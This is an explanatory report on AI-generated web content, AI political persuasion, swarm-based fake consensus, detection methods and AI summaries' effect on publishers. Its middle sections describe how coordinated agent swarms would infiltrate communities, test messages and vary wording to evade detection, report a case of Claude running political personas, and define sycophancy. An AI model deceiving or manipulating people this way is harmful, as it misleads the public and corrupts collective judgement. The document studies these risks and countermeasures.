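Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from January 2019 to August 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimate that by the end of that period about 24% of pages contained text written or edited by AI, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 33% among English-only pages and 17% among pages with no English. About 30% of .com pages contained AI text, compared with 6% of pages on American government and university domains.

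A share of 24% means about 316 pages with AI text for every 1,000 without. The magazine's original filter would pass 32 of those 316 and 950 of the 1,000, so only 3% of the pages that got through would contain AI text. The web as a whole therefore has a far smaller share of AI text than the example, although particular websites may come close.

These estimates depend on software that detects AI text, which makes many mistakes. Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms on pages from before 2022, when almost no text came from AI. Their main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. When tested on AI text, it caught 72% of the English examples in one large collection and only 36% of the examples in other languages.

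Researchers can correct for a detector's errors if they know how often it makes them. Suppose it flags 27% of a set of pages, catches 72% of AI text and wrongly flags 4.5% of human text. If *x* is the true share of AI pages, then 0.27 = 0.72*x* + 0.045(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 0.33. But if the detector caught 90% of AI text, *x* would be 0.26. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with two detectors for English. They had to take the catch rate from test collections, because nobody knows which pages on the open web are AI-written. Much of the test text came from older models, so the true share could be higher than they estimated if text from newer models is harder to catch.

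*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center essay, used the same main detector but found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English pages from July 2026. If the detector catches 72% of AI pages and wrongly flags 1% of human pages, correcting for these errors would raise Pew's figure to about 13%. Pew probably set a stricter threshold, since it flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. The difference between 10% and 33% therefore seems to come largely from different choices about how much AI involvement counts and which pages to include.

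Estimates for new pages are more consistent. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also put the share at 35% for newly published websites, using a different archive. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random selection. When Pew compared its detector with a commercial version from the same company, the two agreed on 96% of pages, but they would have agreed on about 90% by chance because most pages show no sign of AI.

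Newspapers seem to have less AI text than new web pages. A 2025 audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers, which Visokay and colleagues cite, detected AI use in roughly 9% of them, mostly in small local outlets. There is no comparable estimate for social media, because archives such as Common Crawl miss most of it and detectors are unreliable on short posts. LinkedIn lets users report AI content, and over a million people have done so, according to kaztaira's *「35％がAI製」ネット新規ページで米調査* (2026), an article on a Japanese media blog.

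None of these figures measures falsehood. A roofing company may use AI to describe its services accurately, and a person can lie without any help. Detectors are also much less reliable on a single text than across a million. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it in a check that took seconds. The author denied using AI, creating a dispute that could take months to settle. The organisers had reached no conclusion when Visokay and colleagues reported on the case.

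kaztaira notes that in June 2026 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare reported that bots had overtaken people as a source of web traffic, with AI agents driving much of the increase. Some bots are harmless, such as those that index pages for search engines, so this doesn't show that most online activity is deceptive. But visitor counts have long been a rough signal of human interest in a website, and they are much less reliable if most visitors are machines.

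### A conference with twice as many papers

Academic conferences show the checking problem more clearly than the web does, because they count submissions and ask experts to assess all of them. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, drew about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. In *Explaining the New Policies* (2026), STOC's programme committee thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions in early November 2026, even with the new rules in force.

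Submissions also rose by 50% in a year at SODA and by 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences, according to the committee. At ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they went from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000 in two years. AI is the most likely cause of such a sudden rise at so many conferences, although nobody has counted how many of the extra papers depended on it.

STOC's committee has 99 members. If every paper needs three reviews, each member has to write or arrange about 50 reviews. With 800 papers, it would be about 24. Some of the additional papers may be excellent, since AI can now help people solve important open problems. But the committee complains that authors can do this without understanding the problem or why it matters. It expects many more mediocre papers, and talks by authors who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

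The new rules mostly make papers harder to submit. No author may appear on more than five papers. Authors have to give their names, make their papers public and record a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them explains the work on camera. Even if an agent produces a paper in an afternoon, an author still has to learn it well enough to present it. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn, so the final number of submissions may be lower than 1,665. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but STOC's call for papers requires authors to disclose any substantial use.

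These rules have drawbacks. Reviewers may reject a paper because of a poor talk without considering its technical merits, so a paper with a correct theorem could be rejected because its author is a bad speaker. Reviewers who can see who wrote a paper may favour famous authors. The limit of five restrains prolific authors but not growth in the number of authors. The committee calls the rules experiments, and authors can ask for exceptions.

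In 2026, FAccT, a conference on the fairness, accountability and transparency of computer systems, prohibited authors from using language models to generate text. For 2027 it will allow this if authors disclose it and take full responsibility for the work, as Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preparing for FAccT 2027*. A ban is hard to enforce when detectors are unreliable, and it mainly restricts people honest enough to obey it. Disclosure also depends on honesty, but authors have less reason to hide something the rules permit.

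### Unseen content and unwanted content

Much of the new AI text may have few readers, which would limit how many people it can mislead. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how many other sites link to them and how important those sites are. The two least connected groups, which include dog-walking services and local clubs, accounted for 79% of the growth in AI text. In the best-connected group, only 12% of pages contained AI text. That group has about 4% of all pages, but somebody who followed links at random would spend about 30% of their time there.

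Search engines may also limit how much AI text gets published. A study by the marketing company Graphite, which the American broadcaster KTVZ republished, found that the AI-written share of new articles had stayed roughly stable for a year. Graphite suggested that publishers had noticed that such articles did badly in search results.

This reply applies well to ordinary readers, who can ignore most of the web. It applies less well to people who must look at everything, such as conference reviewers or the officials who read public comments. It may also become weaker for ordinary readers if their agents search obscure pages for them.

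Another reply is that misinformation depends more on demand than on supply. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that people who want false stories could already find plenty of them, so producing more will make little difference. An earlier study by Grinberg and colleagues supports this view. They found that 1% of the Twitter users they tracked during the 2016 American election accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources. If most people hardly see such material and a few seek it out, a tenfold increase in supply need not increase the number of believers tenfold.

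But demand explains less about readers who do want the truth. They may get worse answers if careless pages crowd out careful ones, or stop trusting accurate reports because they can't tell them apart from the rest. The 2016 figures also cover only sources that researchers had already identified as unreliable, so they would miss false content from sources that looked respectable. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, a summary by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert of a 2025 symposium in Oxford, describes the evidence on actual effects as limited and mixed. The case for expecting serious damage to public debate therefore still depends more on reasoning about how it could happen than on any measured change in what people believe.

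### Can agents do the checking?

This mechanism would weaken if agents cut the cost of checking enough. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested a program that uses a language model to split a long answer into separate facts, search Google for each one, and decide whether the results support it. On about 16,000 facts, the program agreed with paid human checkers 72% of the time. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged that the program was right in 76. It cost 19 cents per answer, compared with $4 for the human checkers. At those prices, the number of answers would have to grow more than 20-fold before checking them all cost more than it did with human checkers.

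Political claims are harder to check because the evidence is often scattered or in dispute. In the 2024 AVeriTeC competition, 21 teams built systems to assess real claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. A system scored only if it reached the right verdict and found good enough evidence for it. The winning system did this for 63% of claims. Both tests used models now well out of date, so current agents would probably do better.

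Fact-checks from a mostly accurate model may not help people judge what is true. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed participants political headlines, some with a verdict from ChatGPT. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks by humans did. When ChatGPT wrongly labelled a true headline false, people believed the headline less, and when its verdict on a false headline was unsure, they believed the headline more. A better model would make fewer of these mistakes, but the experiment shows that the remaining ones can still mislead people.

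If a million people see a false story, one good fact-check could serve them all. Agents make that check harder to reuse when they write a thousand versions of the story, because somebody has to match each version to the check. Agents could also do the matching, which is much easier than investigating a claim from scratch.

The source of an item can sometimes be easier to check than its content. Cameras and editing programs can attach a cryptographic signature to a picture or video to show where it came from. Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert point out that text has no equivalent. A signature would identify the source but would not show that the content was right, and a reader who trusted only signed material would miss honest writers who had no signature.

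Checking tools can also help before publication. STOC's *Experimental Program* describes how the 2026 conference offered authors feedback from a version of Google's Gemini tuned for mathematical rigour. When an author catches a mistake this way, reviewers do not have to find it. But if authors and reviewers rely on similar models, both models could miss the same error.

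## How groups of agents could persuade people and fake public agreement

People who cannot check a claim often judge it by how many others believe it. This works fairly well if those others formed their views independently, but a group of AI agents could exploit it by posing as a crowd. A single agent could also change people's minds by arguing with them. Researchers have tested chatbots' arguments on tens of thousands of people, but the evidence on artificial crowds comes from a few small experiments.

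### How a swarm would work

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) make an influential version of the argument about crowds in their *Science* article, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, and adjust to people's reactions. The agents need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

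In this account, the agents first join online communities. Each keeps up a persona for a long time and picks up the local slang and concerns, so other members come to see it as one of them. The swarm tests many versions of a message and keeps those that get the best response. Accounts with no visible connection to one another then post the message in many communities. People tend to adjust their opinions to what they think their peers believe, so some come to accept the message and repeat it themselves. Schroeder and colleagues call the result a synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree.

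Faking grassroots support, or astroturfing, is much older than AI. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) points out that AI makes it cheaper and can make the messages seem to come from a wide range of people. *AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis* (2023) describes an early test from 2020, in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent over 30,000 emails, supposedly from constituents, to more than 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote half and a language model wrote the rest. The machine-written emails drew only 2% fewer replies than the students' emails.

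A swarm would do more than write, whereas older botnets (networks of automated accounts) mostly repeat the same text on a schedule, which makes them fairly easy to spot. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper about Africa, also distinguishes swarms from groups of fake personas that people still largely direct. In a 2025 draft of their article, Schroeder and colleagues expected human operators to keep steering swarms in the near term and the agents to make only limited adjustments of their own.

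Exposing a swarm might not end the harm, because people who learn that many accounts are fake may stop trusting real ones. Anybody can then dismiss a genuine opponent as a bot. Swarms could also harass journalists or politicians until they withdraw from public life, well before investigators discover that the abuse is coordinated. Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and expect the most damage on platforms that reward engagement and do little to verify who is speaking.

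### What a thousand voices are worth

Suppose that *n* people each estimate the cost of a new bridge. Their errors are equally large on average, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

fully independent estimates. If *r* is 0, every voice counts in full, because one person's overestimate tends to cancel out another's underestimate. If *r* is 1, everybody makes the same mistake, and the whole crowd is worth one person. Even a low correlation has a large effect. With *r* = 0.1, a thousand voices carry the weight of about ten, and further voices add almost nothing, because the total can never exceed 1/*r*.

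Swarms could damage collective judgement by making real people less independent, even if nobody counted the fake voices. For example, 100 sincere residents whose errors have a correlation of 0.01 are equivalent to about 50 independent voices. If they all start repeating what they read in the same infiltrated forum and the correlation rises to 0.1, they are equivalent to about nine.

Fake voices are even weaker evidence than the formula implies, because it assumes that each speaker is at least trying to be right. For example, an undecided reader might see ten strangers answer a yes-or-no question, where each stranger is right 60% of the time. If all ten independently give the same answer, the chance that it is correct is about 98%. If one operator runs all ten accounts and would give that answer whatever the truth, the chance is still 50%. A reader who cannot tell these cases apart will be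 far too confident.

A swarm of agents can also misrepresent public opinion without changing anyone's mind. If 100 residents comment on a plan, 40 might support it and 60 oppose it. Adding 50 agents that pose as supporters would raise apparent support from 40% to 60% of commenters.

Real crowds are only partly independent, because voters share news sources and supporters of a party often repeat its arguments. A sensible reader already gives a thousand similar posts less weight than a thousand independent opinions, so the damage from a swarm depends on how much less independent its accounts are than they look.

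### Persuasion by a single chatbot

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with British adults (42,357 in the published version) about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes, then rated it again. On average, the conversations moved opinion 9.4 points further than in a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the change.

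The models did best when they supplied a lot of information. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average. This somewhat weakens the swarm argument, which gives tailored messages a large role, although a swarm would also tailor its language to gain acceptance in a community. About 30% of the factual claims made by the most persuasive combinations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The researchers also trained a small, freely available model to be about as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so an operator would not need a leading AI company's permission.

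For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly matched 2,306 citizens with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 American presidential election, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* On a 100-point scale, Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her, and Harris supporters moved just over two points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine. In Canada and Poland, the shifts averaged about ten points.

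Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained after a month. For comparison, they put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. But the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. They had also agreed to listen to it, whereas a voter at home can close the chat window.

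*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with a real campaign advertisement as part of two experiments with 19,145 people. Chatbots raised support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper college tuition by about 20 percentage points, while the advertisement, a video of 30 to 60 seconds, raised it by 13.5. The chatbots had far more of each person's time, so the result shows that a conversation persuades more than an advertisement, but is weaker evidence about which persuades more per minute. Participants gave their opinions immediately afterwards.

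AI is also more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, elite debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, although they had chosen the topics and prepared for weeks. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed, which suggests that the advantage came from the amount of information the AI could deliver. Participants had almost no ability to tell which speakers were making inaccurate claims.

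The same study has the longest follow-up. Among people the researchers surveyed again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. One conversation therefore seems to have only a small lasting effect, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

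A short-lived effect can still matter if people act on it at once. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions. In the larger of two experiments, talking with an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause. An operator who wants to show a government that the public is angry may therefore get more signatures, all of them genuine, by mobilising supporters than by converting opponents.

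### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

These experiments paid people to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether an assistant could persuade people who were using it for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial one and recruited registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against each user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted into a conversation.

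The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation, which the researchers gave another group at the end, moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

Lack of opportunity was part of the reason. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, 40% of users of the biased version never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If the hidden arguments affected only the other 60%, the effect on them was about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.6), still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks seem to persuade people much less than a sustained argument does.

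The total effect also depends on how many people a persuader reaches. Suppose a state has a million voters and the experimental shifts carry over to real votes. If 1% of voters had an openly persuasive conversation, about 2,100 votes would move. If half the voters used a biased assistant, about 5,000 would move, which could decide a close election. The second figure assumes a shift of one percentage point, an estimate so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. The calculation gives more reason to watch the few companies with popular assistants than to fear small operators, who would struggle to reach half a million people.

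### Several agents at once

None of those experiments tested a group of agents, but Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) did in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*. They varied the number of agents in a discussion and found that several agents shifted people's opinions more than fewer did. Participants reported feeling pressure to conform, especially when the agents disagreed with them, and younger people were more susceptible.

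*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) put 127 people from Britain and America into group chats with three GPT-4o agents. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, two agents agreed with the participant and one dissented. In the third, the two agents who had agreed switched to opposing the participant, one after the other. On factual questions, participants changed their opinions fastest and most when all three agents opposed them from the start. On questions of value, the differences between conditions were smaller and less consistent. People may treat agreement as evidence about facts but see less reason to copy another person's preferences.

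Unity among the agents could also backfire when they sounded repetitive or scripted, because participants often suspected coordinated pressure and held their original view more firmly. A convincing swarm would therefore need agents that differ from one another and respond to what people say, as Schroeder and colleagues predict.

The agents' behaviour can matter more than their number. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants and an agent heard the same persuasive argument. Participants became more willing to accept the argument when the agent accepted it. When the agent resisted, they changed their attitude to eating habits less than people who had no agent with them. One visible doubter may therefore weaken a synthetic consensus, and a swarm cannot stop real people on an open network from doubting.

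Adding AI agents to a group may sometimes reduce polarisation. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) arranged participants in small networks and had them choose and revise statements on a divisive topic over eight rounds. Networks that were half human and half AI ended up less polarised than all-human or all-AI ones. The researchers call this result preliminary. Less polarisation is welcome if people have found common ground, but it could also mean that they have drifted towards the positions the models tend to choose.

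All these groups were small, and the people in them were taking part in a study. In Lee and Lee's experiment, they also knew they were talking to AI. A real swarm would hide that it was AI, which might make it more persuasive, but it would have to compete with friends, news and everything else on the screen. No experiment has yet measured how a hidden group of coordinated agents affects opinion on a large social network over months.

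### Influence operations and the 2026 midterms

Some operations already have features of a swarm. Anthropic's April 2025 report *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* describes a commercial influence service that used Anthropic's model Claude to run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X. Claude wrote material for the accounts and decided when they should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. People still chose the clients and the goals, so the operation was not a self-directing swarm.

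In the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues cite more recent reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. These conversations resemble the persuasion experiments more closely than a flood of posts would. Schroeder and colleagues describe another tactic, in which the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The articles seem to be meant for programs that collect text for training language models, so that future chatbots will repeat the claims.

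Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads during the American midterm elections of November 2026, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. This count comes from the journalism institute Poynter and is cited in Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (November 2026). Republican-affiliated groups were behind about 90% of the ads. Some ads used AI only in place of stock footage, while others were deepfakes, including an invented monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and over 70% did not disclose it, Fortune reported that month.

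These advertisements are evidence about deception and disclosure, but not about agents. An advertisement delivers one message in one direction, and viewers usually know that somebody paid for it. It does not join a community, reply to people or pose as a hundred neighbours. The amount campaigns spent on the ads also doesn't show how many votes they changed.

### The case against alarm

Sceptics argue that mass persuasion has always been hard. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large covert operation on Twitter, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues, who report these figures, reply that human labour limited the operation and that it also aimed to spread distrust. But cheaper labour would not give the other 99% of users a reason to pay attention.

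Deceptive use of AI in the 2024 elections was also more limited than researchers had expected, according to *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India. The paper attributes this partly to fear of prosecution and damage to reputations. Those risks deter a candidate much more than an anonymous foreign operator, so the result is less reassuring about covert swarms.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that demand for false stories is limited, which bears on how much the volume of AI content matters. In 2023 they also argued that better fakes may make little difference, because propagandists could already produce convincing material and often do well with crude material. They said the same of personalised messages, because the evidence that these persuade much better than general ones is weak. Hackenburg and colleagues have since supported this by finding only a small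 effect from personalisation. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) cites Simon, Altay and Mercier in concluding that early fears about AI deception seem overstated and that evidence of actual influence is scarce.

People also resist persuaders they distrust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports this effect in an experiment where ChatGPT argued for views that most academic economists hold. If opposing campaigns use equally good agents, much of their influence may cancel out, but one side may have better agents or fewer scruples.

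The sceptics have the stronger argument about messages. Outside paid studies, few people will spend ten minutes debating with a chatbot, and most of the effect fades within months. Their evidence is weaker on the risk from synthetic consensus, because studies of advertisements measure the effect of hearing a message, while a swarm would change how many people seem to believe it. The small group experiments suggest that this can matter, at least on factual questions. A swarm could also mislead officials or journalists about public opinion even if it persuaded hardly any voters.

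### Detecting coordination

Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms continuously look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, and have outsiders audit the results. This approach does not require deciding which opinions are true. Platforms could also offer users an optional "AI shield" that labels or hides posts from suspected swarms.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), a simulation with no human participants, suggests that monitoring only text, or only the agents that broadcast to many others, misses influence that passes between peers. Detectors therefore have to examine relationships between accounts. Operators can respond by making their agents more varied. They lose some control over the message, but the agents become more convincing.

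False alarms are a serious problem because most accounts are genuine. Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts and a swarm controls 10,000 of them. A detector that catches 90% of the swarm and wrongly flags 1% of real accounts would flag 9,000 fake accounts and 99,900 real ones. Over nine in ten flagged accounts would belong to real people. The mistakes would probably affect activists most, because genuine protest movements also post similar messages in sudden bursts. Labelling such accounts or reducing their reach would do less harm than deleting them, but it would still penalise people for organising.

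Platforms may not want to search thoroughly for fake accounts, since these accounts increase the activity figures that bring in advertising revenue. Schroeder and colleagues suggest denying revenue to swarm content and requiring audited figures on bot traffic. They also warn that a government could use badly designed rules to punish platforms it dislikes, and that many politicians themselves benefit from manipulation.

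### Proving that a user is a person

Provenance tools record where something came from. For a swarm of agents, the origin of an account matters more than the origin of what it posts, because a real person may post AI-written text and a fake account may post a real photograph. Stronger logins and reputation systems would make accounts harder to steal or fake, but they would not show that two accounts belong to different people.

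*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a credential meant to show that a user is a real person without revealing who they are. A trusted issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials. The applicant's phone then stores a secret key. When the person joins a website, the phone proves that it holds a valid key without showing which one, and generates a code that is different for every site. The code lets the site recognise a returning user and limit each person to one account without learning the user's name. Two sites cannot match their codes to follow the same person.

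An operator who wants a thousand personas would then need a thousand credentials. If people rented theirs out for $20 each, the swarm would cost $20,000, which would deter a lone troll but not a government. A credential also cannot prove that its holder wrote a post, because the holder may have handed the account to an agent. Credentials don't make opinions independent either, so a thousand verified people who repeat the same assistant's advice may contribute very few independent opinions.

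Credentials protect anonymity much better than rules that make people post under their real names, which endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. But the issuer still knows who has applied, and an authoritarian government could refuse its critics a credential or demand a version that lets it trace them. Millions of people have no official identity documents, and using fingerprints or eye scans instead creates new privacy risks. A strict limit of one account would also hurt people with good reasons for having two, such as a teacher who discusses work under one name and an illness under another.

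Several of these drawbacks depend on how widely sites require a credential. A site could let anyone read and post anonymously but count only verified accounts in its polls, petitions and trending topics. That would make a majority harder to fake, although readers might come to take unverified people less seriously.

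## What happens when agents do the reading

Many people now ask an AI system a question and read its answer instead of the pages behind it. The system turns the question into searches, picks some of the results and condenses them into a few paragraphs, usually with links. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) explains that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many of its results pages, draw on supporting web pages as well as the model's memory. With both overviews and agents, software chooses what to read, whereas people used to choose from a list of links themselves.

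### Fewer visits to the sources

Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice the previous year's fall, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat reported in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Over an earlier two-year period, search referrals fell by 60% for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day and by 22% for those with more than 100,000, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Referrals from chatbots grew but still made up less than 1% of all referrals to publishers.

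Total readership has held up better. Page views at Chartbeat's publishers fell by only 6% from 2024 to 2025, because more readers came directly or through emails and apps. Axios considers a fall of that size normal after an election year. But *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that American visits to top news sites fell from about 68 million in November 2024, the month of a presidential election, to 47.6 million in August 2026. The size of the fall in search referrals also depends on the starting date. According to Press Gazette, they fell by 33% in the year to November 2025 but by only 21% since May 2023, so they must have risen by almost a fifth between May 2023 and November 2024.

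The best evidence that AI summaries cause some of the loss comes from an experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). It recruited 1,065 Americans to use a browser extension for two weeks, which removed Google's AI overviews for a randomly chosen group. Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked an average of 0.38 ordinary results when they could see the overview and 0.61 when they could not, so the overview cut clicks by 38%. People with overviews did not search more often and were no more satisfied with their results.

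If the 42% of searches that show overviews would otherwise bring as many clicks, on average, as the other 58%, overviews reduce total clicks by about 16% (0.42 × 0.38). That is a substantial loss for publishers, but it could not alone explain a 40% fall in one year. Some of the rest may come from people asking chatbots instead of searching, and from Google's more conversational AI Mode.

The effect on Wikipedia seems smaller. Google made overviews standard in the United States in May 2024, months before Germany or France. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this gap to compare about half a million English articles with their German and French versions. Search visits to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the others, or roughly 100 million visits a month. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States,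 so if American readers caused the whole drop, their search visits fell by 12% to 14%. Wikipedia carries no advertising, but it recruits its volunteers and donors from its readers. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports a warning from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors.

The steepest decline is at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Its users asked 207,169 questions in March 2014, 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 969 in September 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, "Stack Overflow below 1,000 questions a month"). The decline began long before ChatGPT, and many programmers blame moderators who closed questions quickly and were harsh to beginners. But the monthly number fell by 47% over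 more than eight years before ChatGPT came out, and then by 99% in less than four years.

Asking an agent is an improvement for the person with a broken program. But a Stack Overflow answer was public, so other users could add that it no longer worked in the latest version, while an agent's answer stays in one person's chat history. According to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company replies that its critics confuse a change in how people get knowledge with its disappearance. That is fair to the millions of old answers, but it doesn't explain who will write new ones. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors found that those with the highest reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate.

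### What licensing can replace

A news site that gets 35% of its visits from Google loses 14% of its total visits if those referrals fall by 40%, but its reporting costs as much as before. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

AI companies pay some publishers for their content. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, which is about 1% of the Times's revenue. Google says that about 400 publishers take part in its licensing pilot, as Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*. Google also disputes publishers' reports of lost traffic, and its head of search has said that the overall volume of clicks is "relatively stable".

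In an article about their experiment, Agarwal and Sen argue that licensing may replace some advertising income but not the chance to turn a visitor into a subscriber. Small publishers also have little power to bargain for a licence. Google now lets sites keep their content out of its overviews, an option it expanded under pressure from British regulators. But a publisher that opts out will probably not get its visitors back, because the overview still appears with material from other sites. Publishers would have more leverage if most of them opted out together, but each has a reason to stay while the others do.

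Over time, the loss of income could also make agents' answers worse. If a local newspaper closes and no reporter attends council meetings, an agent has much less to summarise, however well it searches.

### Similar answers

Homogenisation is the narrowing of the range of ideas or wording when many people rely on similar models. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues studied how more than 70 language models answer open-ended questions. They asked 25 of the models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". Switching to another company's model may therefore add less variety than a user would expect.

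People's own work can also become more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers considered the stories with AI ideas more creative, and the less creative writers gained most. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, but it made the stories more similar to one another.

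The same can happen with judgements. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question and each is independently right 60% of the time. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all follow an agent that is right 90% of the time, each person is right much more often, but the majority is right only 90% of the time. Real voters are less independent than this, so their majority has less accuracy to lose. When people make decisions only for themselves, such as which fridge to buy, the agent is simply an improvement.

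Experiments on metaphors and stories are weak evidence about political or scientific beliefs. Mass media also gave large audiences the same account of events long before AI. With AI, one system's habits could for the first time shape how people frame questions in every field at once, from medicine to local politics.

### Agreeable answers

Sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to tell users what they want to hear, has nearly the opposite effect to homogenisation. If a landlord and a tenant each ask whether rent control works, a homogenising agent gives both the same answer, while a sycophantic one tells each that they are right. An agent can do both by using the same stock arguments and wording for everybody but changing the verdict to suit the user.

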